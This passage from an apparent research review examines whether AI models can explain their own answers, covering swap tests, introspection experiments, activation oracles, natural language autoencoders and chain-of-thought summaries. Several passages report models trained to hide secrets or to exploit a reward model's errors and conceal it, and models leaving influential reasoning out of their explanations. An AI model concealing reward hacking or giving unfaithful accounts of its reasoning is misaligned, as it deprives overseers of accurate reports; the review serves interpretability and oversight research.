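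The predictors were five other language models: three open ones with 20 to 32 billion parameters, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Each saw a question, the target's answer and a second, similar question, and had to guess the target's answer to the second. The questions came from seven public datasets, on heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, income, bank marketing, employee turnover, and dilemmas about which pedestrians a car should hit. A typical question gives an employee's age, pay, job and years at the company, and asks whether the employee will leave soon. Except in the car dilemmas, the second question used another record that differed in at most two details. Using existing records avoids the implausible cases that editing a record can create, such as a patient whose details are medically inconsistent.

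Across 7,000 such pairs, 1,000 from each dataset, explanations helped with all 18 targets, with gains ranging from 11% to 37%. The average gain also varied by subject, from 6.0% on the car dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes. For the Qwen 3 models, the team also gave the predictors the raw chain of thought instead of the explanation written for the user. The chain of thought helped less, although it was more than five times as long.

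Some of the gain may have little to do with the particular target. Without an explanation, the predictors expected the target to change its answer in 17% to 39% of the cases where it didn't. Explanations reduced this error rate to between 12% and 20%, but an explanation from any sensible source might have had a similar effect.

People may also gain less than these predictors did. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 volunteers to guess GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. With GPT-4's explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a normalised gain of about 5%. With only about 700 guesses in each condition, a rise this small could be chance. But their average confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale. Two judge models, tested on a larger set of questions and explanations, gained about 15 and 31 percentage points,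 though part of that may be because they could decline to guess. On the questions the volunteers also answered, a judge model's guesses matched theirs only about 60% of the time.

### Swapping the explanations

Mayne and colleagues ran a *swap test* to find out whether it matters which model writes the explanation. They replaced the target's explanation with one written by a different-family model that had given the same answer, and had the predictors guess again. The answers had to match because an argument for the opposite answer would mislead a predictor. They also excluded predictors from the explainer's own family, in case those predictors found its writing easier to use.

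In one case, as in the loan example, two models gave the same answer for different reasons. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave soon. GPT-5.2 stressed the employee's short time at the company, while Claude cited low pay, a junior position, age and education. In the second question, the employee had more education and had been there longer. GPT-5.2 now predicted that the employee would stay, but Claude's prediction did not change. All five predictors guessed correctly when they had each model's own explanation, and wrongly when the team swapped the explanations.

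Such cases were common enough to give every family an advantage when its models explained themselves. The last column below, which is not in the paper, divides the gain from outside explanations by the gain from the target's own:

| Target's family | Gain, own explanations | Gain, outside explanations | Own advantage | Outside share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 points | 91% |
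| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 points | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 points | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 points | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 points | 92% |

The advantage of self-explanation that Mayne's team emphasises is small, though it was statistically significant in every model family and held even when the outside explainers were stronger models. The predictors got about 29% of their guesses wrong without an explanation, so 1.7 to 4.3 points of normalised gain amount to about 0.5 to 1.2 extra correct guesses in every 100. Outside explainers provided 88% to 95% of the benefit with no information about the target except its answer. Most of an explanation's value in this test therefore seems to come from a general understanding of the question. For example, a model trained on the risk factors for heart disease can usually explain why another model predicted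 it.

A second experiment swapped explanations only between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, at four levels of reasoning effort. Each model's own explanations beat the other's by 3.4 to 8.9 points. The outside explanations delivered 72% to 90% of the gain, a lower share than in the first experiment. An investigator who relies on one outside explainer could therefore lose more of the gain than the family averages suggest.

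The outside models in the table were fairly strong, because the team used at most the top three models from each family. Removing this limit added four smaller models, Gemma 3 1B and three Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, but barely changed the gain from outside explanations. The gain fell from 31.7% to 31.5% for the GPT-5 models, from 28.0% to 27.8% for Claude and from 30.2% to 30.1% for Gemini. If the small models wrote a fifth of the explanations, a 0.2-point drop in the average would mean that the gain from their explanations was only about one point lower than the gain from the rest.

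This suggests that a small outside model can explain a large model's answers almost as usefully as a large one can. The evidence is indirect because the team didn't report the small models' explanations separately. The team also used those explanations only on questions where the small model had given the same answer as the target, and those answers may have been easier to explain.

Qwen 3 0.6B did badly when it explained its own answers, but that doesn't contradict this. It gave nearly the same answer to every question in a dataset, so even sensible reasons would have been a poor guide to its next answers.

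A model's own explanation had the smallest advantage over an outside model's on the car dilemmas, at 0.9 points, compared with 4.6 on breast cancer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let the car kill four men rather than swerve into four women. It explained that the numbers were equal and that it would not intervene. When the team swapped the men and women, GPT-5.2 had the car swerve, which killed the men again. Its explanation didn't mention gender, and an outside model that cited the same principle would have misled readers too.

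### Where the advantage could come from

The swap test shows that a model's own explanations contain extra information, but not how the information got there. In a summary of the study, Mayne, Kang and colleagues suggest that the model might observe its own reasoning process, or that it might have learned facts about its own behaviour during training. Most of the target models could also draw on their chains of thought, which the outside models never saw. This can't be the whole reason, because the Gemma 3 models don't write chains of thought and still had an advantage, although theirs was the smallest.

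The order of the answer and the explanation may also matter. The team randomized which one the target gave first. When the explanation came first, it could have influenced the answer, which an outside model's explanation could not have done.

A model could also explain itself better than an outside model can without observing its own processing. If GPT-5.2 has learned that new employees tend to leave, it will use this both to predict what an employee will do and to explain that prediction. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly attributes models' advantage at predicting themselves in earlier studies to their access to their own learned concepts, and says these results don't demonstrate that models are aware of their own processing.

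On that account, a model with concepts similar to the target's should share some of the advantage. The same paper describes a study in which models were better at predicting models that resembled them, with no further advantage for predicting themselves. A small model from the target's own family might therefore explain it better than an unrelated one. Mayne's team excluded explainers from the target's family, so we can't tell from its results whether GPT-5 nano would explain GPT-5.2 better than a small Qwen model does.

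### Predicting a model's exact words

The largest advantage for self-knowledge comes from an experiment on prediction rather than explanation. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models about answers they hadn't yet given. For example, a model might be asked for the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount". If it would have written "Fuji", the right answer is "u". The models had to reply without a chain of thought.

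Without extra training, the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as a rule that always gives the most common answer. The team then trained each model on up to 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. On new kinds of question, Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, generally the stronger model, predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o with 36.6%. GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples, so more data didn't close the gap.

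In a further test, the team changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The training included no questions about GPT-4o itself. Where its answers had changed, GPT-4o predicted the new ones 35.4% of the time and the old ones 21.7%, so it can't have been relying only on what it had memorised about its earlier behaviour.

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts details of its own answer, such as the second character, by *self-simulation*. In a single pass, its early layers work out the word it would have written, and later layers extract the character. This would be privileged access, because an outsider can't run the target's weights. But it gives the model access to its answer, not to the process that produced it. Similarly, a person asked to name a mountain might predict that they would say "Fuji" without knowing why Fuji came to mind first.

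A simpler objection to these comparisons, raised in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), is that a model may predict itself better than it predicts another simply because the two learned from different data or in different ways. Binder's team tested pairs of models in both directions, which rules out the possibility that one model is just better at predicting, but each model might still be better at predicting models like itself.

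### Questions on which outsiders do as well

The advantage disappeared when Binder's team tested predictions about what influences an answer. After training, Llama correctly predicted whether it would give in to a user asking "Are you sure?" 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, trained to predict Llama's behaviour, was right 76.5% of the time. Models also failed to predict features of long outputs, such as the main character's name in a story, possibly because this requires simulating too much in one pass.

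Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, studied questions closer to those an explanation should answer, such as whether a change to the prompt would change the model's answer. Even strong models made simple mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 was asked how many hours a puzzle would take and told to give a smaller number than the correct one. It ignored that instruction all five times and answered 1. When asked which part of the prompt had most influenced its answer, it chose the instruction. But removing the instruction did not change the answer, while removing the request for hours changed it every time, usually to 60 minutes.

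Zeng's team then trained three smaller models to answer such questions and tested them on one another's behaviour. One task was to estimate how likely an edit was to change the target's answer. Qwen3-8B could do this for Llama 3.1 8B better than Llama could for itself. Another pair did show an own-model advantage. These are the scores, where zero means no better than always giving the average:

| Target | Score of Qwen3-8B | Score of GPT-OSS 20B |
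|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.129 | 0.067 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.085 | 0.125 |

Zeng and colleagues conclude that an explainer's general ability matters at least as much as whether it is explaining its own behaviour. The mixed results support that, but all the scores are far below the maximum of 1. When both kinds of explainer score this low, a test could easily miss a modest advantage for one of them.

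Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked about behaviour in a broader sense. They used nine evaluations of traits such as discrimination, lying under pressure and giving in to a user who objects. In the last of these, a model had to predict, for each school or university subject, how often it would abandon a correct answer. The researchers showed the models the exact test questions and compared several ways of predicting the measured rates. A correlation of 1 would be perfect:

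| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the target's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The target, asked about itself | 0.24 |
| The target, asked about capable AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models, each asked about itself | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

The third row overstates the outsiders' success because it averages the answers of several models, which cancels some of their errors. In a fairer comparison, a model's answers correlated at 0.27 with its own behaviour and 0.25 with other models', so there was still almost no sign of self-knowledge. Asking a model about itself also introduced a bias. On the evaluations where a high rate was harmful, models that saw only a description of the situation gave rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

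### Why the results differ

The studies tested different kinds of knowledge. A model about to write "Fuji" has that word in its activations, so training can teach it to report the second letter. But a model's tendency to give in to users across hundreds of conversations is not present in any single pass. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that this difference explains why Binder's team found an advantage and they did not. It would also explain why Binder's team found no advantage in their "Are you sure?" test, since giving in depends on a later turn of the conversation. The reasons that Mayne's target models gave fall between these cases. A model may represent an employee's short time at the company while it answers, but another model could infer the same reason from general knowledge of why people leave their jobs.

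A model can have an advantage in explaining itself only where it differs from other models. Binder's team chose models that behaved differently on its tasks. In Blandfort and Pawar's evaluations, only about 4% of the predictable variation in which subjects were hard for a model was specific to that model, so self-knowledge could have helped little. On tests of whether agents follow a company's policies, the model-specific share was as high as 97%, but the models still predicted their own behavior poorly.

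Binder's models needed thousands of examples before they could predict themselves at all, while Mayne's targets explained themselves without special training. A more capable outside model can make up for its lack of inside information when the task is mostly general reasoning, as Qwen did with Llama. But GPT-4o's greater ability didn't help when the answer depended on Llama's exact next word.

An outside explainer should therefore do well when the target decides as most competent models would, but badly when the target's reason is unusual. Investigators often most want to understand the second case, but it counts for little in an average over ordinary questions. Training an explainer on the target might help. Li's team found that copies of the target generally made the best explainers. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict how edits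 to a prompt would change their own behaviour. The predictions improved, but the team does not attribute this to privileged access.

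## Does reading the target's activations make a second model a better explainer?

When the target's reason is unusual, its text may give no sign of it. A second model that reads the target's activations could in principle still report that reason, but if the target is closed, only its owner can provide the activations.

### Putting an activation where a word would go

Li and colleagues give the explainer a question with a gap in it, such as "What does ___ mean at layer 12?", and fill the gap with an activation v from layer ℓ of the target. If the two models' lists of numbers don't match, the learned map Π_ℓ converts v first. The 70-billion-parameter Llama explainer, for example, needs 8,192 numbers where the 8-billion-parameter target has 4,096. Training adjusts the explainer's weights and Π_ℓ to make the right description E more likely:

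loss = −log p(E | Π_ℓ v, ℓ)

Training requires correct answers, but nobody knows for certain what an activation means. For the first of three tasks, the team used features from a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that breaks an activation down into a few active directions. Another model had already labelled each feature based on texts that strongly activate it. When the team checked 100 descriptions that had scored zero against these labels, they found that bad labels caused about 44% of the failures.

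The team therefore also scored each description by what it predicts. A simulator model reads the description and predicts how strongly each word of a text will activate the direction in question:

score = 100 × correlation between predicted and actual activity

The explainers trained only on single features. The harder test used full activations, which combine many features at once.

### Likeness mattered more than size

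These are the scores with Llama-3.1-8B as the target. The similarity column shows how closely the target's features are active in the same places in both models:

| Explainer | Similarity to target | Single features | Full activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (a copy of the target) | Identical | 45.1 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B (the previous version) | 94% | 44.6 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (the chat version) | 89% | 42.7 | 46.9 |
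| Llama-3.1-70B, aligned conversion | 54% | 45.2 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random conversion | Not reported | 39.5 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, random conversion | 0% | 40.6 | 21.1 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | – | 33.7 | 38.9 |

On full activations, the 70-billion-parameter model did worse than every small Llama model. It also did worse than the method in the last row, which uses no explainer and repeats the label of the nearest feature in the training data.

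The likely reason is that separately trained models generally use different directions for the same concept, such as "city names". A copy of the target already uses the target's directions in its own later layers, so it only has to learn to put them into words. An unrelated model also has to learn, from the same examples, how those directions correspond to its own. With 0.8% of the training features, the copy reached 89% of its final score on full activations, while Qwen reached 46%.

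The two 70B rows support this explanation, because they differ only in how the conversion Π_ℓ was initialized. One started with random values. The other was first fitted to bring the small model's activation for a text close to the large model's activation for the same text, which raised the score from 12.6 to 33.8. Qwen's conversion wasn't fitted first, so its score of 21.1 may understate what it could do. Its similarity of zero is also weak evidence that it lacks the target's concepts. The measure applies the target's directions to Qwen's activations without translating them, so it would be near zero even if Qwen had all the same concepts.

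The model most similar to the target isn't always the best explainer. With Gemma-2-9B as the target, a judge compared each explainer's descriptions with the labels. Gemma-2-9B's chat version scored 57 out of 100, an exact copy of the target scored 43, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 34. The chat version's extra training in following instructions seems to have outweighed its small mismatch with the target.

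### Predicting what a change would do

The other two tasks are closer to explaining an answer. In one, the target completes "Paris is the capital of", and the researchers replace some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer sees the prompt and the inserted activation, and has to say whether the answer will change and to what. In the other, a multiple-choice question comes with a hint, and the explainer has to say how the target would answer without it. For both tasks, the team got the right answers by making the change and running the target again. These are the shares of predictions that were exactly right:

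| Change | Target | Copy of the target | Other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation swapped | Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 54.1% |
| Activation swapped | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6% | 41.7% |
| Hint removed | Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 58.1% |
| Hint removed | Llama-3.1-8B | 63.8% | 56.7% |

The copy was the better explainer every time, but mostly not because it read activations. In the hint task, it doesn't receive any. In the swap task, training a Qwen explainer without the activation lowered its score on Qwen only to 59.9%, still better than Llama's score with the activation. The copy may instead have worked out what it would answer itself, as Binder's team suggested for the second letter of "Fuji".

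### Answering questions about activations

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained activation readers to answer any question about an activation instead of describing it in a fixed way. The prompt contains the layer number, some placeholder tokens and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" At each placeholder, the software adds the target's activation v to the explainer's own activation h at an early layer:

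new h = h + |h| × v ÷ |v|

The bars stand for the length of a vector, so the added part is always as large as what was already there. Each oracle started as a copy of its target and then trained on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about the instructions a model had been given, yes-or-no questions about a text, and predictions of the words just before or after the point the activation came from.

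The main tests used versions of the targets trained to keep a secret. In one set, 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B each gave hints about a word, such as "moon", without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looks inside the model. On a second secret, a hidden instruction that the model follows, the figures were 59% and 52%. The oracles matched or beat the best text-only method on two of the three kinds of secret tested.

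An oracle might only recover the prompt from the activations, which would add nothing for someone who can already read the prompt. To check this, the team trained models on invented biographies, gave them only "My name is Maria Silva", and asked the oracle for facts such as her favourite food. Oracles for the open models got about 14% right, and one for Claude Haiku 3.5 got 35%, so some of the information came from the target's weights, not the prompt. But most answers were wrong, and the team warns that an oracle usually gives an answer even when it has little information.

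### Describing an activation well enough to rebuild it

Both of these methods need training questions with known answers. Natural language autoencoders avoid this by having a second copy of the target rebuild the activation from the description. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, measure success as

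variance explained = 1 − (error of the rebuilt activation ÷ error of always guessing the average activation)

Their autoencoders scored 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 is perfect. An autoencoder can score well even if its descriptions are false or unreadable. To make the descriptions readable, the team first trained both copies on Claude's summaries of the text leading up to each activation.

The descriptions have helped explain real behaviour. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts. Descriptions of its activations from well before the reply began repeatedly referred to the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the team to look for and find faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language.

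In another case, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, and Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out 491 before it called the tool. A separate method that traces the influence of features gave the same result.

The team also tested whether the descriptions refer to something that affects the output. When Claude was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", they changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse. They then rebuilt the activation from each version of the description and added the difference to Claude's activations. Claude ended the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

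Finally, the team gave the autoencoder to an AI agent that was auditing a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Its developers had trained this version to exploit known errors in the model that scored its answers, and to hide that it did so. With the autoencoder, the agent could find the root cause without seeing any training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed.

Individual statements in the descriptions are much less reliable. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* repeated the training on Qwen2.5-7B, but with false summaries from Claude instead of honest ones. The resulting autoencoder explained 0.68 of the variance, compared with 0.70 for the normal one, although a judge model rated 99.3% of its claims as implausible. Good reconstruction is therefore no evidence that a description is true. Reconstruction may have stayed good because the false summaries still quoted the last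 word of the text correctly, and that word seems to carry much of the information the second copy needs.

Even the normal autoencoder did badly in this experiment. Its share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during reconstruction training. Anthropic's autoencoder for Opus 4.6 is better. The text supported 64% of its claims about the general theme and 24% of its claims about details. Fraser-Taliente's team therefore advises looking for themes that recur across neighbouring words and confirming them by other means.

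### Explaining odd behaviour that nobody planted

Most of the successes so far involve a secret or quirk that researchers put into the model. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen and colleagues tested whether the same tools help explain behaviour that arises on its own. They include developers of both activation oracles and natural language autoencoders, so they had no obvious reason to want either method to fail.

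Their system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), collects the test cases in four steps:

1. The target answers thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, 30 times each.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and picks out unexpected behaviour.
3. An agent edits the prompt in 10 to 15 ways, collects 30 new answers each time, and records how often the behaviour still occurs.
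4. A judge model checks whether the experiments support the proposed cause.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained a line of code that picks a random number. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min", and Gemma said that with inputs of 10 and 2 the function returns numbers from 2 to 9. The correct range is 2 to 11. Gemma made this mistake in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, so the misleading names had caused the error.

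The team then turned the edits into claims of the form "this edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points". They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and as false if it was at most 15. A predictor model read the conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some runs it could also use one of three tools up to five times: an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder, or a sparse autoencoder with labelled features. These are the AUC scores on 1,294 claims about Gemma:

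| What the predictor had | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two of them made Gemini clearly worse. The result was the same with Qwen3-8B as the target. More tool calls and more activations per call didn't help, nor did an overnight search by Claude Fable 5 for better prompts and settings.

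The predictors did use the tools' output. In one case, Gemma recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't write text. A predictor estimated the probability that Gemma would change its recommendation if the prompt stressed that the chatbot must reply in natural language. It lowered its estimate from 0.50 to 0.25 because none of the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned MiniLM's limitation, and Gemma did not change its recommendation.

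In another case, a user asked about streamers' goals without naming anyone, and Gemma looked up the streamer "xqc". It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions at that point were about famous streamers, and xqc is one. The predictor therefore wrongly lowered its estimate of the chance that changing the default would matter, from 0.56 to 0.32.

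Such gains and losses roughly cancelled out. With the autoencoder, Opus more often said that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on edits that had no effect, but fell from 73% to 63% on edits that changed the behaviour.

### Why the tools helped with secrets but not here

Karvonen's team examined the autoencoder's descriptions for 479 edits that changed Gemma's behaviour. The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited detail and the behaviour, but only three (0.6%) stated that one caused the other. Looser clues appeared for 47% of the edits that changed behaviour, but also for 30% of those that didn't, and adding these clues to the prediction from the conversation raised the AUC by only 0.001. The team didn't run this analysis on the other two tools.

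When researchers train a model to hide the word "moon", the word shows up in the activations but not in the conversation, so an activation reader only has to notice something out of place. Ordinary behaviour is usually caused by a detail of the prompt, such as the name "max". The predictor can already see that detail in the text, and the activations contain it along with every other detail.

The team offers three possible explanations for the missing causes. Activations may not contain enough information, in which case a tool would also need the target's weights or circuits. The information may be there, but current tools may fail to extract it. Or the tools may work but need better prompting. The first explanation seems plausible because a model can represent information it doesn't use. In the loan example, the bank's model could represent both an applicant's postcode and her income but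 use only the postcode. A description that mentioned both would be true, but she couldn't learn from it which one had decided the answer.

CHIVE can only test causes that someone can edit in a prompt, which are the ones a careful reader of the conversation is most likely to spot. The tools might still help where the cause isn't in the text, such as when a model suspects that it is being tested. But nobody can check the answer in those cases, and the team regards failure in cases that can be checked as a bad sign.

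The team also questioned how much the autoencoder had contributed to its published successes. They described four of the published cases to older Claude models, including the Russian replies and the rigged calculator, without giving the cause. In at least 6 of 10 attempts per case, the right cause was among the model's first three guesses. So a model given only a description of the behaviour can often propose the right cause, but identifying the correct guess is harder.

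### Training an outsider on the target's behaviour

The team also used the CHIVE claims to train Qwen3-8B on 23,944 claims about its own behaviour, and trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same claims. They then did the reverse, with Llama as the target. None of the explainers saw any activations. In both cases, the other model predicted the target's behaviour as well as the target itself did, and all four trained models came close to or matched Opus 4.8, which had no such training.

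Li's team had used the same two models and found that each was better at predicting its own behaviour when a hint was removed. Karvonen's team isn't sure why the results differ. The advantage may be fragile, or, because the behaviour was so varied, both models may still have been learning the target's general habits, and any inside information would help only after that. The kind of prediction could also matter. Li's targets answered with a single letter, which a copy might work out in one pass, while a CHIVE claim is about how often something happens across many long answers.

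Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found a different kind of advantage, also without reading activations. Training a model to explain itself changes its behaviour a little, so explanations collected beforehand go out of date. The team trained Qwen3-8B on such explanations while holding its behaviour close to the original:

loss = error on the old explanations + λ × drift from the old behaviour

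The model's behaviour still drifted somewhat. Where the old and new behaviour required different explanations, the model's explanations matched its new behaviour 79% of the time for hints, 82% for moral judgements of Reddit users and 63% for refusals, although it had trained only on explanations of its old behaviour. With λ at zero, the behaviour drifted further and the explanations fitted the old behaviour better.

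The team suggests that the model had learned to produce its explanations with the same computation it uses for its answers. To test this, they swapped activations between prompts at many places in the model. Swaps mostly changed the explanation at the same places where they changed the answer (correlation 0.89, compared with 0.53 for the model trained with λ at zero).

The team replaced all of Qwen's training explanations with explanations of Llama-3.1-8B's behaviour, which were right for Qwen only 53% of the time. The trained Qwen still described itself better than it described Llama, though its accuracy about itself fell from 88% to 69%. This seems to conflict with another of the team's experiments, in which the effect disappeared once 40% of the training explanations were wrong. The errors in that experiment were random, whereas the explanations of Llama described a real model, which may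 be why they did less harm.

If self-explanation works this way, a separate proxy would lack the advantage, because nothing ties its explanations to the target's later behaviour. But Guo's team trained and tested each model on one narrow task. Karvonen's team limited drift in a similar way on the varied CHIVE claims, and this didn't improve the model's predictions about itself.

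## How far can a summary or rationale written by a second model be trusted?

Most people who use a closed model can't read its activations or train another model on its behaviour. They usually get text written by a second model. This text may be a summary of the closed model's hidden reasoning, or a rationale based only on the question and answer.

### Who hides the raw reasoning, and why

OpenAI began showing users summaries of the chain of thought in September 2024, when it released its o1 reasoning models. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) lists user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the chain of thought as reasons for the decision. OpenAI hoped to read the chains for signs of trouble, such as an attempt to manipulate the user. That works only if the model writes freely, so the company couldn't train it to keep its chains within policy. But OpenAI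 didn't want users to see an unrestricted chain, so it showed them a summary written by a model. It acknowledged that this had disadvantages and tried to reduce them by teaching o1 to repeat useful ideas from the chain in its answer.

In a safety report on o1, OpenAI was also wary that the chains of thought themselves might not be fully legible and faithful "in the future or even now". According to OpenAI's current developer guide, its API still doesn't return the raw reasoning.

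Anthropic was more open at first. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, and Anthropic's documentation from mid-2025 shows that it still did so after newer models had switched to summaries. That switch came with the Claude 4 models in May 2025, when the software developer Simon Willison quoted the company's note about it. On Claude Opus 4.7 and later models, Anthropic returns no reasoning text unless the customer asks for the summary. *Through the Judge's Eyes* (2025) notes that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, like GPT-5, gives users only a brief summary.

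A company that hides reasoning to protect a trade secret or prevent misuse also has a reason to leave things out of the summary. So customers can't assume a summary is complete, even if the summarising model works well.

### Two chances to lose information

Even an accurate summary of a chain of thought can miss part of the model's computation, because the chain itself can leave it out, as the hint tests showed. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), researchers inserted errors into the reasoning of R1 models on school mathematics problems. In 55% to 78% of cases, the models gave the right final answer without correcting the error in the text. An accurate summary of such a chain would include the error and leave the right answer unexplained.

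The second loss happens when the summary leaves out something the chain contained. With a closed model, outsiders can't tell the two losses apart. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) examined summaries of GPT-5.5's reasoning on logic problems. Fourteen gave only the answer, and 15 gave a vague, incomplete proof. GPT-5.5 may have reasoned vaguely, or the summariser may have dropped the details.

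The same study could locate the fault more precisely for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, because that model's raw chains are public. For 91 statements that the model correctly judged unprovable, only 11% of the chains named the missing fact. The rest reached the right verdict for the wrong reason, so a summary that gave the correct reason would have been less faithful to the chain.

### What happens to false starts and doubts

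The summariser's instructions partly determine whether a summary mentions abandoned ideas. In *Simple, Scalable Reasoning via Iterated Summarization*, a Stanford course project, a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 attempted 60 competition mathematics problems. A Qwen model summarised each attempt, and the distilled model tried again with the summaries in its prompt. Plain summaries averaged about 400 tokens, while a new attempt could take around 9,000. When instructed to highlight changes of approach, Qwen wrote summaries that often described abandoned approaches, unlike summaries from the other methods.

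After five attempts, the student got 70.8% of the problems right with plain summaries and 74.2% with summaries that stressed changes of approach, a gap close to the margin of error. Giving the student only its earlier answers, with no reasoning, raised its accuracy from 62.9% to 68.3%, which is most of the gain from plain summaries. A summary can therefore help solve a problem without containing much information about the earlier reasoning. The project also tried using R1's student as the summariser, but it often tried to solve the problem instead, which would mix the summariser's reasoning with the target's.

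Some summarisers are prompted to remove hesitation. *R3* (2025), a project on models that grade other models' answers, shortened R1's chains with a prompt to remove "redundant or unnecessary thinking loops". Annotators rated the faithfulness of 84 shortened chains at 2.8 out of 3 on average. That is a good score for conveying the main argument, but a loop that looks redundant may be where the model was uncertain of its answer. R1 corrected its answer about Python only at step 38, and a summary that kept just the successful argument would hide how close it came to giving the wrong answer.

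Models also leave things out when they summarise their own reasoning. *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (2025) describes Claude 3.7 Sonnet trying many combinations in a number puzzle, then recalling only a few of them when asked for its full history. The paper suggests that this happens because models aren't trained to summarise their history and because they give too much weight to recent text. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted passages into models' reasoning that changed their answers. When asked for an explanation, the models left out the inserted reasoning in over 90% of the cases with extreme hints. These results concern self-reports, and a separate summariser told to report everything might do better.

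*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz et al., 2026) reports a considerable number of unfaithful summaries of closed models' reasoning. One summary presented a step-by-step solution to a competition problem, although Claude Opus 4.8 had stated the answer in its reasoning before trying to solve the problem.

### What summaries can still offer

A summary of a model's reasoning can include information that the final answer lacks, since models often acknowledge a hint only in their reasoning. They did so in 55.4% of the hint-influenced cases in *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026). In another 11.8%, neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged the hint, so a summariser would have no acknowledgement to pass on.

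Raw reasoning is also often too long for people to follow. *ReTrace* (2025) presents it as diagrams with summaries at several levels of detail. Users described the model's strategy better with these than with the raw text, and found the task less demanding. This supports using summaries to learn the main line of argument, especially when the reader can check a step in the full text. Anthropic states that its summaries preserve the key ideas of Claude's reasoning, but its customers can't check them against the full text.

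### Why knowing the answer invites a post-hoc rationale

An outside explainer that sees only the question and answer has to invent the reasoning between them. A model solving a problem may reason its way to an answer other than its first guess, but the explainer only needs steps that lead to the answer it was given, and several sets of steps are usually plausible. In the loan example, an explainer that saw a low income and a refusal would probably cite the income, even though the bank's model had used only the postcode.

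When developers have good answers but no reasoning to train a student model on, they sometimes have a model write the reasoning from the answers. In *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) study how strongly the known answer shapes this reasoning. They call this influence *anchoring* and measure it in three ways.

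Lexical anchoring is the share of the answer's words that also appear in the reasoning. It excludes common function words and words already in the question, and gives rarer words more weight.

Trajectory anchoring measures how much seeing the answer reduces the writer's uncertainty about each next token:

average over tokens of [H(next token | Q, text so far) − H(next token | Q, A, text so far)]

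Q is the question, A is the answer, and H is entropy, which is higher when the model spreads its probability over more tokens. A text can score high without using any word of the answer, if the answer determined what came next at each point.

Probabilistic anchoring measures how much easier the reasoning R makes it to predict the answer:

[ℓ(A | Q, R) − ℓ(A | Q)] ÷ [−ℓ(A | Q)]

Here ℓ is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. If the reasoning raises ℓ from −2 to −1.2, the score is 0.8 ÷ 2 = 0.4. Sound reasoning should also make its answer easier to predict, so a high score alone doesn't show that a text is a post-hoc rationale.

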